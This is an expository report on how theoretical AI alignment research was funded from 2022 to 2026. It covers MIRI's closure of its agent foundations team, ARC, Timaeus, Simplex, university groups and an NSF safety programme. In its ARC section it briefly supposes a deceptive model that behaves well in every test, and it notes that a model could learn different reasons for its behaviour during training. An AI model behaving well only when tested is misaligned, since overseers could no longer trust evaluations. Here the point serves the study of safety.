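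Their standard uses an imaginary market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price on a given day can serve as the reasoner's probability on that day. A slow but reliable process keeps publishing proofs. The market meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. These profits and losses include those under every outcome that the published proofs have not yet ruled out.

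For example, suppose no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, and the market keeps charging 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if a given digit is a 7, for digits further and further out. A trader could sell one share for each digit. Because it would pay out only about one time in ten, it would gain 5 cents per share on average, or about $50 after 1,000 digits. If it kept its bets small compared with its remaining stake, it could make unlimited profits with limited losses. A market that meets the criterion can't be exploited this way, so its price must move towards 10 cents.

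Garrabrant and his colleagues also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. They proved that, in the long run, its prices settle into a consistent set of probabilities. If a simple program can list a series of true statements, the algorithm learns to price them near $1, often long before their proofs appear. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the criterion doesn't constrain the price of any one statement on any given day.

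### MIRI's change of strategy

In 2013, MIRI dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute, and decided to concentrate on technical research. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. It started moving towards public communication and governance research in 2023, and in January 2024 it published a strategy that put policy and communications first.

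Stewart, a new member of the communications team, wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the change came because MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon replaced Nate Soares as chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI was hiring communications staff and had started a two-person technical governance team, which it wanted to expand to five to eight people by the end of the year. One member of that team, Peter Barnett, had recently written a report with Jeremy Gillen, a former Long-Term Future Fund grantee. They argued that without fundamental advances, training powerful AI would end in catastrophe by default.

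In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and backed the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that this type of work would produce significant results soon enough to matter. MIRI's leaders did not fault the team's research and called some of it "stellar".

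### Could MIRI have afforded the team?

MIRI probably had enough money to keep the team. In December 2024, it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve after spending about $5.6 million. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. At the level of spending planned for 2025, the reserve would last about 2.4 years. Keeping the team would have reduced that to about 2.1 years if the team cost $1 million a year, which is a guess based on roughly five researchers with overheads.

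The decision was a little harder than the December figure suggests. Earlier in 2024, MIRI had expected its reserves to drop below two years of spending, the minimum it aims for. Then the stock market rose and MIRI spent less than planned, perhaps partly because the team had gone. MIRI also didn't know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund policy work. Even so, it was hiring and planned to raise its spending to between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025.

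MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, but rejected both. Under fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives and manages donations for a project that has no charity of its own. The group's funding would have been restricted to its own work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, already had such an arrangement with MIRI. Sponsoring the team would have cost MIRI little beyond some administration, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why it rejected that option. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

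One reader of the announcement asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause in AI development wouldn't want to host research that could use the extra time. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member still thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI continued to sponsor other alignment work and expected to sponsor more. In 2026, Gretta Duleba, a former communications manager at MIRI, confirmed in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, but that it was now a much smaller part of MIRI's work.

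The team therefore closed because its sponsors had lost confidence in the work. Good Ventures' decision to stop supporting MIRI can't have forced the closure, because MIRI was still spending large gifts from 2020 and 2021. The new policy work didn't start the decline either, since MIRI had begun cutting back its alignment research at least a year before it turned to governance. The new strategy may still have made it easier to close the team, because MIRI now had another use for the money and its managers' time.

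### Where the researchers went

By August 2024, Demski had been out of work for just over a month and had not secured a grant. He opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pay monthly, and wrote that he would much rather live on donations from many people than keep justifying his work in grant applications.

Readers told Demski to ask for more. One had chosen to give $50 a month partly because that was the highest level on offer. A typical six-month stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund paid at an annual rate of $80,000, which would take more than 130 supporters at $50 a month or 14 at $500. One person signed up for $500. Another reader suggested Manifund, a funding site through which American donors could claim a tax deduction, and Demski later set up a project there.

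By January 2026, Demski's funding had improved and was more secure than that of most independent researchers. He reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that he had obtained grants and donations covering both 2025 and 2026, and was looking for money for 2027.

Leaving MIRI changed how Demski worked. MIRI had kept much of its research private, and he had come to think this slowed it by cutting it off from feedback. He said there had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the team found a good enough result, but he was not sure what. After leaving, he ran a project at AI Safety Camp with four mentees, two of whom became his co-authors, and began posting recordings of the meetings. He published two conference papers, wrote a post every day in November 2025 and agreed to mentor at MATS in the summer of 2026.

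Sam Eisenstat, who had also worked on agent foundations at MIRI, received an award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, with half to be paid through the charity Ashgro and half through MIRI, which had decided against hosting the team a year earlier.

That round's main track had six evaluators, including Soares and Bourgon, and supplied $251,000 of Eisenstat's award. The fund publishes each track's total but not each evaluator's view, so the award doesn't show that Soares had changed his mind. Still, an established theorist was able to raise a large sum in 2025, even with little prospect of support from Good Ventures.

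MIRI announced that Garrabrant, too, would continue independently. The fund's published list for 2025 shows no award to him, but it leaves out a few awards. He may also have had other income, so we can't tell from one funder's list whether he was short of money.

### Small meetings in place of an institute

An adviser to the team in June 2024 had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep it. After talking to the researchers, the adviser decided they would be better off with their own institution, which could raise money and choose its research freely, than in an organisation with no hope for their work. Another person thought theorists might now get funding more easily from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. But the team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and the adviser expected the researchers to work separately under an umbrella organisation, at least at first.

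By 2026 several small groups and meetings had taken over parts of MIRI's old role. Iliad runs conferences on the mathematics of alignment, and Demski wrote his two papers for its 2024 and 2025 meetings. Iliad also planned a conference on agent foundations for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026. It was to be the third in a series, according to Iliad's call for applications, *Announcing*. The topics included decision theory, causality, logical induction and bounded optimality, the study of how to act as well as possible with limited computing power. Such meetings let researchers who work alone test their ideas on people who understand them, but don't pay their salaries for the rest of the year.

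The Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design in 2025. Together these awards made up 0.7 percent of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in that round, or 2.4 percent with Eisenstat's award included. The fund awarded MIRI $1,607,000, but $1,392,000 of this depended on matching donations from others. The remaining $215,000 was less than Eisenstat's award.

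In spring 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar for thirty participants at Hostačov, near Prague. AFFINE covered their food and accommodation, as it had promised in *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*. The mentors included Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic work the Long-Term Future Fund had supported. Because experienced mentors are scarce, participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to mark the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them.

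The organisers wanted participants to look for better ways to state the alignment problem, and told them not to do experiments or anything else they could finish in a month. At first the participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Some participants worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but several of these participants found the seminar more useful than governance events, so the organisers later decided to invite such people deliberately.

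AFFINE reported that participants gave an average rating of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, and 8.6 for its effect on how they understood the alignment problem. A month later, they were still in touch with about seven people each. These figures are good evidence that people enjoyed the month and made useful contacts, but they don't measure whether anyone did better research as a result. Because the seminar discourages quick output, there was little else to measure so soon.

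AFFINE was still short of money about a month after the seminar, when it asked donors on Manifund to pay its core team of three the minimum wage for two months. In that time the team would recruit mentors, write funding proposals and look for money for a second seminar, planned for January 2027. They also wanted to start a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that could support several research organisations.

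### Too slow, too remote, or necessary?

Soares and Yudkowsky are unusual critics of agent foundations because they had sponsored the work for years. Their objection was about time. In March 2026 a contributor to an online forum reported much the same view from others, writing in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* that people seemed to think theory could not move fast enough if powerful AI was close, and that warning the public mattered more. The contributor thought this looked right at first glance, but still wanted someone to try using AI to speed up the theory.

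Other critics object that the theory is too remote from current AI. Engineers train language models on vast amounts of text, and nobody writes down the models' goals or makes them search for proofs before they act. A theorem about an agent that does have written goals and search for proofs may not apply to a language model. These critics worry that learning systems could overtake agent foundations, as they overtook earlier careful work in logic-based AI.

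Defenders of agent foundations reply that current models are the wrong systems to study. The organisers of a July 2026 talk in Finland argued in allai.events' *Research Talks* that alignment probably has to work on the first try, on systems that may be fundamentally different from today's. They would start from the properties people want in such systems and work back to basic questions about agency and self-modification. AFFINE's organisers add that funders reward results they can easily understand, which draws newcomers towards easier problems. These arguments give good reason to doubt that experiments on today's models will be enough, but much less reason to think that this particular mathematics will fill the gap.

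Results since 2024 partly support both sides. Demski's first paper on trust treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. His second allows any action to carry some risk of disrupting the agent's own computation. For example, a robot that plugs in a heater might cut the power to its own computer. This is more realistic, but Demski calls it an incremental improvement.

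Demski is more excited about condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts. *A Summary of Condensation* explains that the theory addresses how people divide the world into concepts, which often seems arbitrary, so two minds might divide it differently. In his review, *Condensation*, Demski compares Eisenstat's goals with John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. Both researchers want to explain when it makes sense to posit a hidden variable behind observations. A good theory of when people and AI systems would arrive at matching concepts might help researchers specify what an AI should care about. Demski hopes condensation will lead to formal definitions of agency, alignment and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) that still apply when the AI's understanding of the world changes.

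Agent foundations research continued after MIRI closed its team and produced a new theory of concepts, a more substantial result than the critics might have expected. But none of this work has yielded a training method that engineers can use now, as Soares and Yudkowsky feared.

Their objection about time has also weakened because AI has sped up some mathematical research. By April 2026, mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) reports that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. That summer, OpenAI used a model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000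 on each, so a $40,000 stipend would pay for twenty attempts at that price, though OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026).

Some agent foundations researchers have found recent AI models more useful in their own work. AFFINE's organisers quote Demski as saying that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, and that he could now keep making progress with it. The organisers found the later Fable model much better still at technical mathematics. This is informal evidence from a few users, but it fits what other mathematicians report.

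The organisers nevertheless doubt that AI will do the most important part of the work. They expect models to improve fastest on problems that are precisely stated and have answers that are easy to check, but their field hasn't yet found the right way to state its problems. A current model could probably prove many consequences of the logical induction criterion, for example, but someone first had to think of judging beliefs by whether a trader could exploit them. This division of work may not last, since Quanta Magazine describes cases in which AI systems both formulated and proved a conjecture. Even so, a proof checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its definitions, so someone still has to judge whether a definition of trust fits the systems that companies will build.

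For a funder, AI assistance strengthens the case for supporting people who have already found useful definitions, and for paying their computing costs, but weakens the case for stipends to newcomers who would mainly work out proofs. Even with AI assistance, the theory may not apply to trained neural networks, and only experiments on real models can test whether it does. In January 2026 Demski wrote that he had found someone interested in trying experiments based on his ideas about machine learning.

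## How other theoretical alignment programmes fared

Five theoretical alignment programmes outside MIRI have records good enough to check: the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Timaeus, Simplex, Vanessa Kosoy's small laboratory, and the pair John Wentworth and David Lorell. Most of them held steady or grew between 2022 and 2026, which suggests that funders had not turned against alignment theory in general. Timaeus and Simplex, which test their theories on trained neural networks, grew fastest.

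### Estimating failures too rare to find by testing

ARC works on one of the areas that Open Philanthropy favoured in its 2025 call, estimating the chance of failures too rare to turn up in tests. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that does harm only when three independent conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. All three hold for one input in 10<sup>18</sup>, so someone testing random inputs would need about that many to find a single case. But someone who understands the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent can test each one separately on about three million inputs, then multiply the three results.

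ARC hopes to do the same for whole networks by calculating from their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Its "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that, for any network design, some method of this kind can estimate the average behaviour of networks with random weights at least as efficiently as testing them on samples. The method must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, because a deceptive model could behave well in every test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the eventual plan to estimate the chance of catastrophe while a model is in training and to keep training until the estimate is acceptably low.

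So far ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on simple layered networks with random weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited outsiders to improve on it, for prizes totalling at least $100,000. The first networks in the contest have eight hidden layers of 256 units and fewer than 600,000 weights. Large language models have billions of weights, and training gives them a structure that random weights lack. Winer's list of missing pieces includes ways to detect that structure, handle real users' inputs, and define good behaviour mathematically.

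Even so, the work is closer to experiments than it used to be. ARC's earlier research aimed to get a model to report what it "knows". For example, if a burglar tampers with a security camera, a model trained to predict the footage may predict a peaceful scene even though it has information about the burglary. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that this research made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published three posts on obstacles to ARC's plans, including its plans for estimating rare failures. Hilton recommended them in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025). Winer thinks the posts predate much of what is now central to the work.

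The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has stayed small. It had two researchers at the start of 2022, according to *ARC is hiring*, and its theory team later had three permanent members and up to three temporary ones. ARC paused hiring in January 2024. By September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers and was recruiting visitors for stays of about ten weeks.

Turnover was high at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, a summary of tax filings, lists six people in research or technical posts in 2024, earning $122,000 to $328,000 a year. Only two of them were among the five people in such posts in 2026. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and best-known researcher, spent part of this period as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and the 2024 filing lists him as working 15 minutes a week for ARC's board. He was ARC's head again by November 2026,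 when *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reported that he had also joined OpenAI's board.

It is less clear that ARC lost funding. Its revenue fell from $10.0 million in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, but the 2023 figure may include $3.2 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) awarded that year to ARC's evaluations team, which then became a separate organisation, METR. If so, ARC's other revenue fell by about 23 percent. ARC's assets also halved in 2024, to $3.7 million, but that year it made a $4.5 million grant and returned its FTX money. The hiring pause began when ARC still had $7.4 million in assets, so a shortage of cash probably didn't cause it.

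### Two theories that researchers can test on trained networks

Timaeus applies singular learning theory to alignment. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory to explain how models such as neural networks learn when many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Solutions differ in how precisely the weights must be set, and the theory measures this with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of weight settings whose error is within a small amount ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>, so a solution with a lower λ leaves the weights more room to vary.

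An ideal Bayesian learner weighs this room against accuracy. After *n* training examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly *nL* + λ ln *n*, where *L* is the average error per example. For example, a simple solution might have an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one an error of 0.09 and a λ of 50.

| Training examples | Simple solution | Complicated solution | Learner favours |
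|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,361 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,576 | Complicated |

The learner switches at about 43,000 examples. The theory predicts that what a model has learned can change abruptly during training, even if nothing in the data has changed. This matters for alignment because a model could behave well for one reason early in training and for a different reason later. But engineers don't train networks by ideal Bayesian learning, so researchers have to test these predictions on real networks.

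Timaeus started during the worst months of the shortage in small grants. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four Manifund regrantors gave it its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. SFF awarded it $455,000 later that year. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, for work on how training data and network design determine a model's behaviour on new inputs. In spring 2026 Timaeus was hiring three research scientists and an engineer.

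That June, Timaeus's researchers joined staff from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found a much larger nonprofit, Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. They planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant followed in July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks it down into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and the organisation's computing needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant.

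Only part of the $160 million should be counted as support for singular learning theory. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus, but its leader, Geoffrey Irving, is best known for other work, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Manifund estimates that its regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times as much, if grants worked like shares in a company. It made the estimate while raising money for more regranting, and the figure measures how much Timaeus and its successor later raised, not how much safer their research made AI. But the early grants did let Timaeus build a record that larger funders could judge.

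The physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai founded Simplex in 2024. It uses computational mechanics, a theory of how to predict a process whose inner state is hidden. For example, a machine might always be in one of three states and print letters according to rules that depend on its state. Someone who knows the rules but sees only the letters can estimate how likely each state is and update the estimate with each letter. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. As letters arrive, the point jumps around and traces a pattern that researchers can calculate in advance.

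According to the theory, a network trained only to predict the next letter will develop the same pattern in its internal activity. Simplex found evidence for this in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. An interpretability researcher could therefore know what to look for inside a model before examining it. Extending the method to a commercial language model is much harder, because the experiment used artificial training data and nobody knows the hidden rules behind ordinary human writing.

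Simplex began with very little funding. While waiting for SFF's decision in 2024, Shai told a prospective donor on Manifund that the group had $30,000 in advance commitments through SFF, which then awarded it $74,000. By August 2025 Simplex also had a grant from Astera, a science foundation in California (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*). In March 2026 Simplex advertised posts at Astera's headquarters (Simplex, 2026, *Research Scientist*), and SFF awarded the group $647,000 that year.

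### Two mathematical programmes

Kosoy's Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) is developing a mathematical theory of agents that learn with limited computing power. Learning theorists often judge such an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best strategy from the start. If one slot machine pays out 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, a gambler who plays the worse one 100 times before switching has a regret of 20 wins. A good learning method comes with a proof that regret stays small whatever the payout rates are.

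Alignment is hard because an AI system has to learn what people want as well as how the world works, and some mistakes can't be undone. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy aims to prove that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. Such a proof could cover systems that don't exist yet, which experiments can't. But it would be only as useful as its assumptions, and someone would still have to show that a real system meets them.

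Kosoy asked for money on Manifund to hire a third researcher for CORAL and raised nothing. But SFF awarded CORAL $140,000 in 2025, and ALTER (2026), the Israeli charity that pays Kosoy's salary, reports that British government programmes and Open Philanthropy are funding her work and her team until about the end of 2027. That is more security than most independent researchers ever had, and it shows that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was willing to pay for at least some purely mathematical work.

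Wentworth and Lorell study natural latents. Like Eisenstat's condensation, these are meant to explain when different minds will arrive at the same concepts. Suppose two people each watch a separate batch of 1,000 flips of the same bent coin. Either batch is enough to estimate the coin's bias quite accurately. And once you know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. A hidden quantity with both properties is a natural latent.

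If two minds each explain the same observations with a hidden quantity of this kind, each quantity approximately determines the other, however differently the minds represent them. People could then find a concept inside an AI system and have some assurance that it matches one of their own. The theory applies to current models in principle. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000 in 2021 to test the claim behind it, but most of the work since then has been mathematical.

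SFF's 2025 round awarded $258,000 for Wentworth's research and $230,000 for Lorell's. Neither name appears in the 2026 list. They may have had money left, found another donor, or applied and been turned down, so their absence doesn't show that they ran short of money.

### What the growing programmes had in common

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the only list of awards that covers nearly all of these programmes over several years. Eisenstat's programme and Dovetail, a small group working on agent foundations, also received awards and are included for comparison. The amounts below come from the fund's main rounds and include money offered to match other donations.

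| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, general support | $2,179,000 | | $197,000 | | |
| Timaeus | | $455,000 | $343,000 | $276,000 | $829,000 |
| Simplex | | | $74,000 | | $647,000 |
| CORAL | | | | $140,000 | |
| Wentworth and Lorell | | | | $488,000 | |
| Eisenstat | | | $103,000 | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| Dovetail | | | | | $1,019,000 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the combined awards to Timaeus and Simplex grew about fivefold, to $1.48 million. Combined awards in the last four rows, all for mostly mathematical work, grew by only a quarter, to $1.52 million. SFF's round nearly doubled over the same period, from $34.33 million to $63.64 million, so those four rows' share of it fell.

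But the result depends on the starting year. Since 2024 the mathematicians' total has risen about fifteenfold, while the total for Timaeus and Simplex has risen three and a half times. In 2026 Dovetail alone received more than either Timaeus or Simplex, so theorists did not need experiments to get money from SFF.

Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the difference. Its grant to Resolution is about a hundred times what the mathematicians in the table received in 2026. Funders have good reasons to prefer theory that comes with experiments. Resolution's founders argue that using both gives researchers two ways to catch false progress, which matters more when AI systems do much of the work and produce results faster than people can check them. Experiments also let a grantmaker who can't follow a proof see whether a prediction came true.

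Having an organisation may matter as much as having experiments. Timaeus and Simplex could hire people, whereas a funder could hardly have spent $108 million on two people, Wentworth and Lorell. Resolution's founders expected that one large organisation could raise money more easily than several small ones, and more easily pay for the security that AI companies might require before sharing their best models. Dovetail's award fits this explanation better than the one about experiments. However, ARC has been an organisation all along and grew only from two researchers to five, which suggests that having an organisation isn't enough for fast growth, though ARC may have chosen to stay small.

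Relying on a single donor doesn't distinguish the programmes that grew from those that didn't. Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. ARC received money from SFF and Open Philanthropy, and Cause IQ also lists $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge and $1,500,000 from Effective Ventures. Jaan Tallinn funded the mathematicians' 2025 awards. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined SFF's round as a donor and supplied $1,435,000 of the $1,519,000 that went to Eisenstat and Dovetail, or 94 percent. Eisenstat and Dovetail would lose almost all of that support if he left the round, and his foundation had already stopped supporting MIRI two years earlier.

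These records are good evidence that theory as a whole did not lose its funding. They are much weaker evidence that experiments explain which programmes grew. Only two programmes in the comparison clearly test their theories on trained networks, and both are organisations, which could also explain their growth. Most of the funding gap between these two and the others comes from one very large grant to the successor of one of them.

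Resolution could also narrow the gap. Its founders name agent foundations among the areas they might work on, and the $108 million includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. But they plan to hire experienced people rather than those who still need a lot of mentoring, and they acknowledge that this could leave early-career researchers with fewer opportunities.

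## How university alignment groups were funded and where the money ran short

Many of the experienced researchers Resolution wants to hire trained at universities, where a doctorate can take five years. A university usually pays its professors for most or all of the year, but they have to raise much of the money for the rest of the group, including students' stipends and tuition, postdoctoral researchers' salaries, and computing.

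Many groups combine several kinds of funding. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges support for three laboratories at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, from funders including the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the research offices of the US Army and Navy, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Bosch and Lockheed Martin. One student also had a government fellowship. A student paid from a single grant may lose that income when the grant ends, even if the laboratory has enough other funders to continue.

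Philanthropists often fund university groups for two to five years at a time. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* records $1 million over two years from January 2024 for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal models of their users and of themselves. Donors also make gifts, from which universities usually take less for overheads. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $743,500 in April 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. A donor can decline to renew its funding or go bankrupt before paying. Korbinian Kettnaker lost the money for his doctorate at Cambridge when FTX went bankrupt.

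Short grants also work badly for doctorates. Suppose a student costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, and takes five years to graduate. A two-year grant of $1 million would pay for five students, but they would need another $1.5 million to finish. If the funder allowed it, a cautious professor would admit two students and spread the money over five years.

Government grants go through peer review and add a contribution to overheads such as buildings and administration. The US government had on average repaid about 60 percent of Harvard's overhead costs, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025), and said in 2025 that it would cap future overhead payments to universities at 15 percent of a grant's research costs. The two percentages have different bases, so they aren't directly comparable. Under the cap, $100,000 of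 research would bring at most $15,000 for overheads, and the university would have to cover any remaining overheads.

These grants can also end suddenly. The University of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* describes how NSF ended six of the university's awards in April 2025. The terminations took effect immediately, and NSF would reimburse only costs from before that date. The university had 30 days to report on progress and account for the money. A professor who had promised a student several more years of pay had to find the money elsewhere.

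Companies support students and donate access to their products. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) acknowledges an Apple fellowship for one researcher and free use of an OpenAI model. A professor usually loses a fellowship when the student who holds it leaves. Free model access saves a group money but can't pay a stipend, and the company can end it whenever its priorities change.

### Berkeley's five-year grant

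The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, had unusually secure funding. Open Philanthropy paid for its launch in 2016 because it expected an academic centre to help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. In 2021, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support for the centre.

| Grant for the centre | Amount | Length | Average per year |
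|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.1m |
| Students and postdocs, November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $100,000 |
| Renewal, January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.4m |
| Interns, amount updated May 2025 | $1,050,000 | 2 years | $525,000 |

By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $17.1 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000, according to the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95 percent of this total. The first three grants in the table now total $17.7 million. The difference probably comes from the 2021 grant, whose amount Open Philanthropy updated in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

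Some support went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that can hire people and buy equipment for a university group. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 for a computing cluster at the centre and a part-time administrator to run it. A separate grant for interns began at $500,000, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists it as $1,050,000 after a May 2025 update.

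The five-year grant was due to end around January 2026. The intern grant is worth less than a quarter as much per year, and it pays for interns' stipends, software and computing rather than for doctoral students or permanent staff. Open Philanthropy was still supporting other AI safety work at Berkeley. It lists $2,587,634 for computing there, and *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records a $775,000 gift in February 2025 to a laboratory that studies how people and AI systems interact.

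None of these grants is equivalent to the one that expired, but the Berkeley centre didn't necessarily run short of money in 2026. It may have had a renewal that the funder hadn't published, other donors, or unspent money from earlier years. Universities can also often arrange to spend a grant after its planned end date. A shortfall at the centre is therefore an inference, whereas Kettnaker's lost grant is documented.

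University groups also lost senior people. Samuel Bowman, who founded the Alignment Research Group at New York University, went to Anthropic. Anca Dragan, who ran the InterACT Lab, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models. David Krueger advised the British government's AI taskforce in 2023 while at Cambridge, and later moved to the University of Montreal.

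Companies could offer professors higher pay and better access to advanced models, so these moves aren't evidence that the universities had run out of grants. Open Philanthropy made its gift to the InterACT Lab after Dragan had joined Google DeepMind. A group can therefore have money for students but less of its professor's time. Some university groups still got support indirectly. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group* lists a grant to BERI for MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group.

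### The government's safety programme

In February 2023 NSF opened a programme that could have made universities less dependent on philanthropists. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two rounds, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. For each $10 million round, NSF planned up to five awards of at most $800,000 for up to three years, and up to four of at most $1.5 million for up to four years.

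Open Philanthropy had much less control over this money than over its own grants. NSF usually asks three to ten outside experts to review a proposal, then a programme officer makes a recommendation. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read unsigned reviews, but NSF made the decisions. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal.

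In October 2023 NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, about $1 million each. Several concerned robots, self-driving cars or power systems. In one, researchers at the University of Virginia planned to create rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then improve the software so that it wouldn't fail the same way again. Only two project summaries were explicitly about generative AI. A Harvard group planned to look for mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT stay within their intended behaviour, and researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to develop ways to check and enforce safety limits on AI systems that generate sequences.

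The programme's rules help explain this mix. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state their assumptions about the system's surroundings and test whether their method met the definition. These requirements are easier to meet for a drone that must not hit the ceiling than for a chatbot that should give honest advice to millions of different people. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, acknowledges that safety is less well defined for chatbots. It adds that most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, formal methods (which use mathematics to check that systems meet their specifications) or work on computer-controlled physical systems. The organisers therefore invited more specialists in machine learning and language models.

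Some of the work was still relevant to alignment. NSF's call gave "competently achieving unintended objectives" as an example of unsafe behaviour, close to the usual description of a misaligned AI. It also invited research on interpreting a model's internal workings. But if the two generative AI projects received average amounts, they account for only about $2 million of the first round. Counting all $10.9 million as alignment funding would overstate both how much universities gained and how much the field lost when the programme ended.

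NSF set the last deadline for 16 January 2024 and later archived the call. Its second-round awards included $400,000 to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis for safer reinforcement learning in machines such as drones, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. He also received $480,000 from the US Army and a gift from the software company MathWorks. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* lists the NSF project as running from October 2024 to September 2027, so it began more than eight months after the deadline. If NSF kept to its $20 million plan, the second round was worth about $9.1 million.

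The workshop participants wanted the government to keep funding such research, partly because companies find it hard to make money from safety. Archiving the call did not cancel existing awards, but the first-round projects were due to end by about 2026 or 2027, and their researchers could not reapply to the programme. Other calls had opened to universities by then, such as the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025.

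### The federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

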